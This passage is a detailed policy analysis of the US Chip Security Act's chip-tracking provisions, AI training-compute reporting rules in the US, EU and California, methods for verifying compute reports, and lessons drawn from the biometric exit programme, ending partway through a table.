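Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the group. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton as the lead sponsor of the Senate version. Foster had wanted a stronger bill, and told Reuters before it was introduced that he planned to have regulators track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The first draft required only the tracking and directed the Commerce Department to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips work. Later texts dropped the study.

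Many of the later changes first appear in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated 15 July. It extended the main deadline from 180 days to a year and listed audits and company certifications, as well as pings, as acceptable methods. That month, industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The timing suggests that lobbying had some effect but doesn't prove it.

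The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gave the result as 42 to 0. The bill's status line in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reads "Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", so members cast recorded votes.

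Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Huizenga drafted a new version as an amendment to the House's defence bill. In July, senators were planning to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate had only a committee version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

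Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the negotiators needed and that they expected to release the text within days. The tracking requirement was then close to becoming law, but its final wording was not yet public.

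The wording matters because the earlier texts differ so much. The table draws on the bill's first draft, the committee's text as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), and the June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

| | First draft, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Defence bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
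| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | The same |
| Limits on the duty | Techniques feasible when the act becomes law | The same, and only "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same techniques, and only as far as Commerce's own recommendations go |
| Alerts to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule must make companies report failed checks | The final rule "may include" such a duty |
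| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

### How a weak system could count as compliance

Under both 2026 texts, "periodic on-site audits or inventories" count as a security mechanism. Suppose a company in the Malaysian state of Johor imports 2,000 advanced chips in January. If Commerce accepted a yearly inventory that the company scheduled itself, the company could send the chips to China in February and have ten months to arrange convincing replicas, and the exporter would have complied with the law throughout.

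Rehman, who claims no legal experience, makes the same criticism of the word "periodic" and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Commerce could write that into its rule, but neither text requires it.

The June amendment also allows periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for. If an American company or its subsidiary signs one, it must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. This is sensible for an American cloud company running its own data centre abroad. But the amendment also allows attestations from any other "entity determined by the Secretary to be reliable", without stating how the Secretary should decide.

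The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" could justify either a lenient or a strict rule. BIS could cite offline sites, older chips and missing landmark servers to argue that pings were not practicable, then accept inventories everywhere. A stricter official could read the same words as requiring pings wherever they would work. The June wording gives BIS more freedom, because it limits the duty to mechanisms that Commerce has recommended. Those recommendations must "effectively detect diversion and smuggling", but they must also be cost-effective and protect American technological leadership. Commerce could emphasise the last two requirements if it wanted a light rule.

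Both texts also limit the rule to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. This protects companies from having to invent something new, but a dispute over whether pings were ready in December 2026 could determine what Commerce can require a year later. Commerce could add stronger mechanisms afterwards, though Rehman calculates that these might arrive four years after the act, with two years for the assessment and two more for the requirement.

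The amendment is stricter about waivers. To drop a requirement, the Secretary would have to find that it unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. He would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance, up from seven days in the July 2025 redraft. This test is much harder than the one DHS faced when it postponed container scanning, and an unwilling Secretary would find it easier to write a weak rule than to justify a waiver.

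### The smuggling cases behind the bill

Bloomberg noted that the committee vote came a week after a Super Micro co-founder was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Transformer also describes fraud charges in Singapore against three men, reportedly over chips that went to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over three months.

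Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

Writing for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) makes the supporters' case in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. She points to $2.5 billion in smuggled sales and argues that sellers lose sight of chips after export. At the $37,500 per chip implied by the Russian deal, that sum would buy about 67,000 chips, or 15 percent of the estimated 450,000 smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough, because smugglers often sell whole servers, but it suggests known cases cover only part of the trade.

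Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told Scott's committee that he regretfully believed computers "are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

The Super Micro case is better evidence for mandatory pings than for the bill as drafted. The alleged conspirators used replica servers to fool inspectors, and the bill would still let Commerce rely on inspections. Dorsey sees the range of methods as an advantage because companies could choose what suited them. But the bill gives that choice to the Secretary, who may set different requirements for different regions and companies. It would be sensible, for example, to require pings in Malaysia and accept attestations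 in Britain.

### What the companies say and what Nvidia has done

The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that the technology is untested had some merit, and the bill's sponsors have partly addressed it. The industry's July 2025 letter asked for a full feasibility review before any legislation. The June amendment requires an assessment before the rule, though not before the law, and requires Commerce to consult the companies at each stage.

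The companies also worry that if foreign governments distrust tracked chips, buyers there may turn to Huawei or another Chinese supplier. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and Nvidia answered that they contain no kill switches or backdoors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporters' fact sheet, says the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. That overstates the June amendment, which states only that the act does not require the Secretary to mandate a kill switch. A foreign buyer might reasonably want a firmer promise.

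Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest in it. In June 2026 six businesses that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They may know the practical problems well, but the law could also bring some of them customers.

Foster says that Nvidia was less doubtful in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an article published on 12 November 2026, that company representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster is a co-sponsor recalling unrecorded conversations, so his account is weak evidence on its own. It became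 more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its location software.

The cost of the servers is unlikely to explain Nvidia's earlier reluctance. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to at most $12.5 million a year. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in one recent quarter selling less advanced chips to China, according to Faisal. The risk of losing foreign customers would matter far more to the company.

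Those customers currently have little bargaining power. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, and the company now wants neoclouds to list their own customers before it allocates them any, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. An executive at one of Nvidia's resellers told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the location software if it helped customers get approval for chips.

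Nvidia could therefore enforce location checks faster than BIS, by refusing to supply anyone who failed them, but I would not rely on it to do so indefinitely. Nvidia announced the policy while Congress was investigating its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. When supply catches up with demand, turning away a suspicious customer will cost Nvidia more than it does now. Nvidia also has a record of resisting export limits. Faisal reports that in 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar chip measure from the defence bill. A legal duty would still apply if the market changed, and would also cover Nvidia's competitors.

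### What BIS would have to take on

BIS was already short of resources. Transformer describes its resources as "extremely constrained" and calls its task of stopping smuggling almost impossible. In April 2026, CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* summarised a Bloomberg article warning that staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at the agency could slow the government's plan to sell more AI chips abroad. The same shortages would also make it harder to check where those chips went.

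The agency has since given itself more work. Under its remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, overseas data centres need a licence to supply companies based in China with computing power above a set limit. Those already over the limit have until 17 February 2027. According to Martin, the new rules also require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS staff will have to review the applications even if they approve most of them quickly.

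The defence bill would add a tight timetable. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026 with the June wording, Commerce would have to send Congress its report by 29 July 2027, publish a proposed rule by 27 September and issue a final rule by 31 December. Commerce would then have 95 days after the proposed rule to collect comments, answer them and finish the rule. DHS took five years to complete the same stage of its facial recognition rule. BIS would also have to deal with the other two chip bills, which would let Congress block certain licences within 30 days and would make foreign companies seek permission to service restricted chipmaking tools in China.

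More staff would help only if BIS's leaders wanted a strict system. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that the White House had shifted towards protecting American chip companies' market share. Exporters waiting for licences will complain to BIS and to Congress, but smugglers have no reason to report diverted chips, so BIS hears more about delays than about diversion. CBP had a similar incentive to avoid delays at airport gates.

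The administration also appears to take diversion seriously. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location verification, and the remote access rule closed a route that was lucrative for chip sellers and data centres. Congress is watching more closely than it did for most of the exit programme. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked "why our government let him do that", referring to Huang's sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Officials now have a reason to fear blame for missing smuggled chips, though that could change once the scandal fades.

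### Following an alert from Johor

Suppose Commerce does require pings, and the 2,000 chips in Johor stop answering on the same day in March.

The exporter would probably see the failure first and ask the buyer to explain. The committee text and the June amendment both allow a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism. If BIS set that at 30 days, the buyer could blame a power fault and gain a month.

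The exporter would then report the failure to BIS if the rule required it. The committee's version would have guaranteed that requirement. Under the first draft, a licence holder had to report only "credible information" that something was wrong, which might not include a chip's failure to respond. The committee's version covered every case in which a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted country, so it would have covered 2,000 chips that did not respond.

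The June amendment makes the requirement optional. An agency that had too few people to follow up alerts, and expected criticism for ignoring them, might prefer not to receive them. Exporters could still report voluntarily, but some would hesitate to draw attention to their customers.

If the alert did arrive, a BIS analyst would look for the licence, the buyer's history and any other chips sold to the same people. The amendment lets Commerce keep a register of each chip's location and user but does not require one, which Rehman also criticises. Without a register, the analyst would have to request the records from the exporter and perhaps from two or three resellers.

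After an alert, somebody would have to visit the building. The amendment lets the Secretary verify a chip's location however he thinks appropriate, but it does not require an inspection or set a deadline for one. An American official has no power to search a Malaysian data centre and would need the owner's consent or help from the Malaysian authorities. BIS could ask Nvidia to go, since it checks customers' sites after delivery, but the company would then be investigating its own sale.

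If an inspector finds empty racks and the importer has closed, the chips are probably in China, where the United States cannot recover them. BIS could refuse licences to the people involved, and prosecutors could charge anyone within reach. The amendment treats a breach of its rules as a breach of the main export control law, so existing penalties would apply. Newsroom America reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review he plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a verified licence before it could connect. That returns to his original idea and might make stolen chips less useful, but it would also revive the argument about kill switches.

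Even if an alert came too late to stop the first shipment, BIS could use it to stop later ones. If the same buyers were receiving 2,000 chips a month through other shell companies, another 4,000 chips would get through during a two-month investigation and 16,000 during an eight-month one. At the price in the Russian deal, those chips would be worth $150 million and $600 million. BIS could avoid most of that loss by suspending deliveries to connected buyers as soon as the alert arrived. But it would need to know which buyers were connected, and it would sometimes suspend deliveries to an honest company because a broken cable had triggered the alert.

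### Choosing where to send a few inspectors

Supporters can reply that a small agency needs alerts more than a large one does, because it can visit too few sites to choose them at random. In an example with invented numbers, BIS can visit 100 of the 1,000 sites with exported chips each year, and the owners of 20 sites have diverted their chips. Random visits would find about two of the 20.

Suppose pings flag 18 of the diverted sites and 5 percent of the honest ones. Inspectors could visit all 67 flagged sites, find all 18 diverted ones and have 33 visits left. If pings flagged 20 percent of the honest sites instead, there would be 214 alerts, more than the inspectors could check. Choosing among them at random would still find about eight diverted sites, four times as many as before, and a good analyst would find more by starting with the largest shipments.

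I find this reply persuasive, because even poor alerts are better than random visits, and BIS can ask the company that sold the chips about any large group that goes missing.

The benefit depends on choices the June amendment leaves to Commerce. Yearly inventories would produce few alerts, and those would arrive months late. If Commerce also did not require companies to report failed checks, BIS would still have to choose which 100 sites to visit based on little more than the export paperwork.

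## Why compute reporting rules have stalled or survived

Compute reporting would be less work for BIS than chip tracking because companies would submit the information themselves. BIS began collecting it within three months of a presidential order in 2023, and the reporting requirement ended a year later when the next president revoked that order. The European Union and California wrote their requirements into statute, and both laws are still in force.

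### Which training runs a threshold covers

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to improve it. So

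training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The table compares it with three other hypothetical models.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the US order's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
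| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion, with 50 billion active for each token | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |

The last model has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It is as large as the third model but needs a twentieth of the compute, so a threshold based on operations treats the two very differently.

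Whether a model must be reported also depends on how operations are counted. A developer who counted each multiplication and the addition after it as one operation would get 6 × 10^25 for the third model and conclude that it was exempt. BIS anticipated this in its 2024 proposal, which included a note that the pair counts as two operations.

### The duty that a president created and another removed

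In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

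The order set the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the theoretical maximum speed of 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent of that speed, such a cluster could finish the training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in about five weeks. A cluster half the size would take ten weeks and fall below the cluster threshold, but the developer would still have to report the run.

BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. That September it proposed a permanent system, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). It would have worked as follows:

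1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would reply with questions about training, security, ownership of the model and safety tests.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer.
4. If the answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

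BIS would usually, but not always, have had warning before a training run began. A company that planned to start training on 1 September would have had to tell BIS by 15 April. But a company that decided on 20 April to start on 1 July would not have had to give notice until 15 July, two weeks into the run.

The reporting burden was small. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time.

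BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction the rule was supposed to carry out, and the proposal stalled.

A companion rule on cloud computing, which Commerce proposed in January 2024, was also unfinished. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. The repeal does not fully explain why this rule stalled, because it had a second legal basis in an order on cyberattacks that Trump signed in January 2021. BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 addresses some of the same concern by requiring export licences.

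### How strong the legal basis was

The reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information about whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that makers of missiles, satellites and cybersecurity software would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know who was building the models and whether they were reliable.

That argument works well for a survey of the industry, but less well for an open-ended series of reports on matters such as whether a model could copy itself, which concern public safety more than military supply. A company might have challenged the rule in court, but the rule never took effect, so no judge had to decide whether the argument held.

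The more important weakness was that the act allows the government to collect such reports but doesn't require it to. The requirement came from the executive order, which a later president can revoke without asking Congress. Biometric exit, by contrast, was based on statutes that no president could cancel, but most of them carried no penalty for failing to finish the system.

Eight months before the repeal, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, argued that politics limited compute regulation more than technology did. They were right about the filing of reports, since BIS had already run its survey and the permanent version needed little more than an email address and staff to read the answers. They were also encouraged by the large developers' willingness to cooperate with the government, but that was not enough to keep the reporting requirement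 in place under a new administration that did not want it.

### Duties written into statute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has declared, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

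These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine model developers began a year later. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the cost of filing a notice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but their main duties are to publish information about the model and to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

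It is too early to judge these laws by their penalties. A year without fines could mean that every developer complied, or that regulators did not know who had failed to. Outsiders can partly check compliance with California's law by seeing whether a company has published its safety plan. An EU notification is harder for them to assess because it depends on a compute figure that the developer calculates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States had established an independent technical way to check such figures.

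### Bills in Congress and the White House accord

Congress could give a federal notification duty a firmer legal basis, but the 2026 proposals go well beyond notification. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One of them, the FRONTIER Act, could create the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

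Several proposals would also limit states' power to regulate AI. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A later Senate draft would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

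If Congress suspended the state laws in 2027 and the federal agency then took several years to write its rules, developers could owe fewer reports in the meantime than they do now. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state reporting requirements in force until the federal ones took effect.

The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day review for the models most capable of cyberattacks but gave officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

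On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four commitments: controls to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

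The accord had no dates until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the ones that the companies then agreed to:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards in place and aimed to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

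These are useful intermediate steps, like those Congress set for railroads, but a company that misses them loses only reputation. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no set date to finish. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract that day, before anyone had examined a model.

The accord also lacks the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that it automatically covers newcomers. The accord applies only to the companies that signed it, and officials already knew about those. If a seventh company trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations next year, it would have no obligations under the accord, and the White House might not know about the model until its release.

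### Checking whether a report is true

A developer who wanted to avoid attention could leave out a training run or report 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review, assesses the technologies that might reveal this and is the source of the readiness ratings below.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
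| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer rented and for how long | Usable now | Misses companies' own data centres |
| Workload classification | Whether a cluster is probably training a model | Usable now with cooperative cloud companies | Nobody has tested it systematically against disguised workloads |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is doing a lot of computing | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot separate AI from other heavy computing |
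| Proof of training | Whether the declared process produced the model | Needs research | Does not reveal a run that nobody declared |
| On-chip metering | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research | No working prototype |

Billing records are the easiest place to start. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, the 1.2 × 10^26 run would take about 83 million hours of H100 time. At 30 percent, the same hours would produce 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. An auditor with only the invoices could not tell the two runs apart. A claim of 10^25 operations would not be credible, however, because it would mean the chips ran at about 3 percent.

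Workload classifiers recognise training from patterns in power, network traffic and chip activity. In cooperative settings, they have done so with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. They can help find an undeclared run, but detecting training does not show that the run has passed 10^26 operations.

On-chip metering would measure this more directly. The H100 already has counters that record operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Researchers have proposed more secure designs. One would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each allowing a limited amount of computing before it needs a new licence. Another would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. This processor would be easier to protect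 than each of the scattered blocks, but it would be a single point of failure.

Even a perfect meter would count one chip's operations, not a whole model's. If 50,000 chips were used half the time for one training run and half the time to answer customers' questions, someone would still have to establish which operations belonged to the run and add them up.

The review cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and four more years for the new chips to spread widely. If chip companies began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and early 2035.

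Proof of training would instead check how a model was trained. The developer would regularly save copies of the unfinished model and record the data used between one copy and the next. An inspector would choose a few of these stages, repeat them on a trusted computer and compare the results. Repeating 1 percent of the 1.2 × 10^26 run would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which is expensive but possible. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

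*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. It concludes that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The researchers set a strict standard because they assume that countries distrust each other and want to keep military uses secret.

A domestic regulator has an easier task. The Defense Production Act lets the government inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, and a training run of this size involves many employees, contracts and electricity bills. Auditors could expose a badly false report through such inspections and testimony. Better technology would matter most for close cases and for training that a company hid abroad or split among several suppliers. The lack of on-chip meters is therefore a poor reason to delay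 a domestic reporting duty, but without them regulators should not treat every reported figure as verified.

Verification also raises privacy concerns. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the checking and how the checkers would protect trade secrets, and they expect companies to resist government access to their chips. BIS had promised to keep the reports confidential, but a meter that sent data continuously would give officials far more to protect than quarterly emailed reports.

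### Whether training compute is the right thing to count

Critics have reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold. The compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold about every 20 months, so a threshold that covers a few companies soon covers many. Some researchers therefore want the EU to raise its figure to 10^26. The EU can change the threshold, but the act has no formula that adjusts it automatically.

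Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 4 × 10^25 next year and about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, below even the EU's threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt more such models, while lowering it would cover many harmless ones.

Supporters can reply that the threshold is meant to find whoever first reaches a new level of ability, and that officials will have studied the original model by the time versions that need less compute appear. This is reasonable if the government mainly wants early warning, but less reassuring if the danger is misuse, because a small model that helps someone build a weapon is still dangerous even if a larger model had the same ability first.

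A developer can also use a large "teacher" model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The developer could then keep the teacher private and release only the smaller model, whose training run falls below the threshold. A rule limited to released models could miss the teacher. BIS's proposal would have handled this fairly well because it covered any training run above 10^26 operations, whether or not the company released the resulting model.

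Distributed training threatens detection more than it threatens the legal duty to report. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the US threshold. If the method worked at a much larger scale, a developer could split the 1.2 × 10^26 run evenly among ten cloud companies, and each would see only 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer would still have to report the whole run, but the cloud companies could detect a false report only by sharing their records. Harack and colleagues expect verification to become possible even though they assume that distributed training will work almost as well as training in one place.

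Training thresholds are hardest to apply to the compute that developers use after the original training. BIS counted fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model, but applied its threshold to each "training run". A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training and as many again for later improvements might have argued that these were two runs, both exempt. California's law avoids this by adding the later training to the total.

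Neither approach counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model can often solve harder problems if it generates more text while working on them. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the trillion-parameter model would use as much compute on 60 trillion tokens of answers as it did in training. A developer could therefore make a system considerably more capable without starting another reportable run, and officials would have to test the system to find out.

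## What biometric exit does and does not teach about AI verification laws

BIS began collecting compute reports 88 days after a presidential order, while the government has spent thirty years trying to record departures from the country. Long delays are therefore not inevitable, and advice about chip tracking depends on what causes the delays. Some people want proof that the technology works before Congress requires it. Others want a flexible law now and stricter rules later. A third group can object that biometric exit is a poor guide to chips, because a few companies could do most of the tracking. People in this debate argue about chips, not airports, so the border evidence below adds to their arguments.

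### Prove the technology first

In March 2024, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said there was "no technological silver bullet" for monitoring exported chips. Supporters would have to show that a method was workable before BIS tried to require it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024).

The best reason for this caution is that legislators have to describe a system before anyone knows which parts will fail. If the description is wrong, officials must either enforce something harmful or exempt everyone. Congress ordered container scanning before a trial had shown how many containers never pass through a port's gates. A hasty chip rule could also let smugglers study the system while it was still weak. Even CSET, which thinks location verification would help enforcement, warns that the method's shortcomings "have received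 insufficient attention to date".

But Estevez did not say what test would count as proof or when it should be run. DHS held exit trials for more than a decade without settling on a definition of success. A demand for proof can delay a system as much as a bad law can, unless someone pays for the tests and has to act on the results.

### Legislate now and tighten later

Supporters of early legislation can answer that the companies best placed to test the technology have little reason to do so. Nvidia has the chips, software and customers for a large trial, but publishing a high failure rate would embarrass it and a low one would invite regulation. A legal duty would give companies a reason to test. The Center for AI Safety says the Chip Security Act would require companies, not the government, to prove that chips were still in authorised places. Dorsey adds that Commerce could require a second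 method if the first proved inadequate.

CSET has the most developed version of this approach, which it offers as advice to policymakers who choose location verification, without urging them to choose it. Each responsible company would start with the method it preferred, and a testing period would give BIS results from several methods in real use, which no laboratory trial could provide. BIS would then either require the methods that had worked best or continue to allow a choice.

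The first version of a verification system risks becoming permanent. In 2000 Congress told officials to combine the departure records they already had, and the gap in those records at the Mexican border remains. Companies that have paid for yearly inventories will have a reason to oppose anything more expensive, and the June 2026 draft allows but does not require Commerce to tighten the rules.

### Why chips may be easier than airports

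The third position is based on how quickly Nvidia has moved. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor chips across their data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Less than a year later, it said it would make the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Unlike biometric exit, location pings need no terminal space and don't delay passengers. The Center for AI Safety points out that chip operators already track power use and temperature, so an approximate location would be a small addition to what they collect.

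This argument does not by itself favour a mandate, because if a few companies can act quickly, they can also run a trial quickly, which reduces the downside of waiting for proof.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a much larger task, arguing that useful tracking would require "vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation, and intensive verification protocols". The two sides are partly describing different tasks. A handful of organisations could set up the pings, but more would have to help when a chip stopped responding.

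### The arithmetic of approvals

*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), a classic study of government programmes first published in 1973, examined a federal project in Oakland, California. The government planned to pay for an aircraft hangar and terminal, which a company would lease and use to create jobs for minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that the money was available, local people seemed willing and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years, almost nothing had happened.

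Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of agreements the project required. If *n* parties must all agree, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so, then

chance that all agree = *p*^*n*.

If a project needs 70 approvals and has a 99 percent chance of getting each one, its chance of getting them all is 0.99^70, or 49.5 percent. At 95 percent each, that chance falls to 2.8 percent. A project can therefore fail even though almost everyone involved is likely to support it.

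The table applies the formula to biometric exit and chip tracking, using rough counts. The air exit count includes the 115 airports where US-VISIT opened in 2004 but not the airlines, so it is a minimum. For chip tracking, we assume that four designers make products the law covers and that one outside organisation runs the landmark servers.

| Task | Who must act | Number | All act, at 99% each | All act, at 95% each |
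|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air exit everywhere | Congress, DHS, CBP and 115 airports | 118 | 31% | 0.2% |
| Land exit, by organisation | Congress, DHS and CBP | 3 | 97% | 86% |
| Land exit, by site | The same three, and 170 land ports | 173 | 18% | 0.01% |
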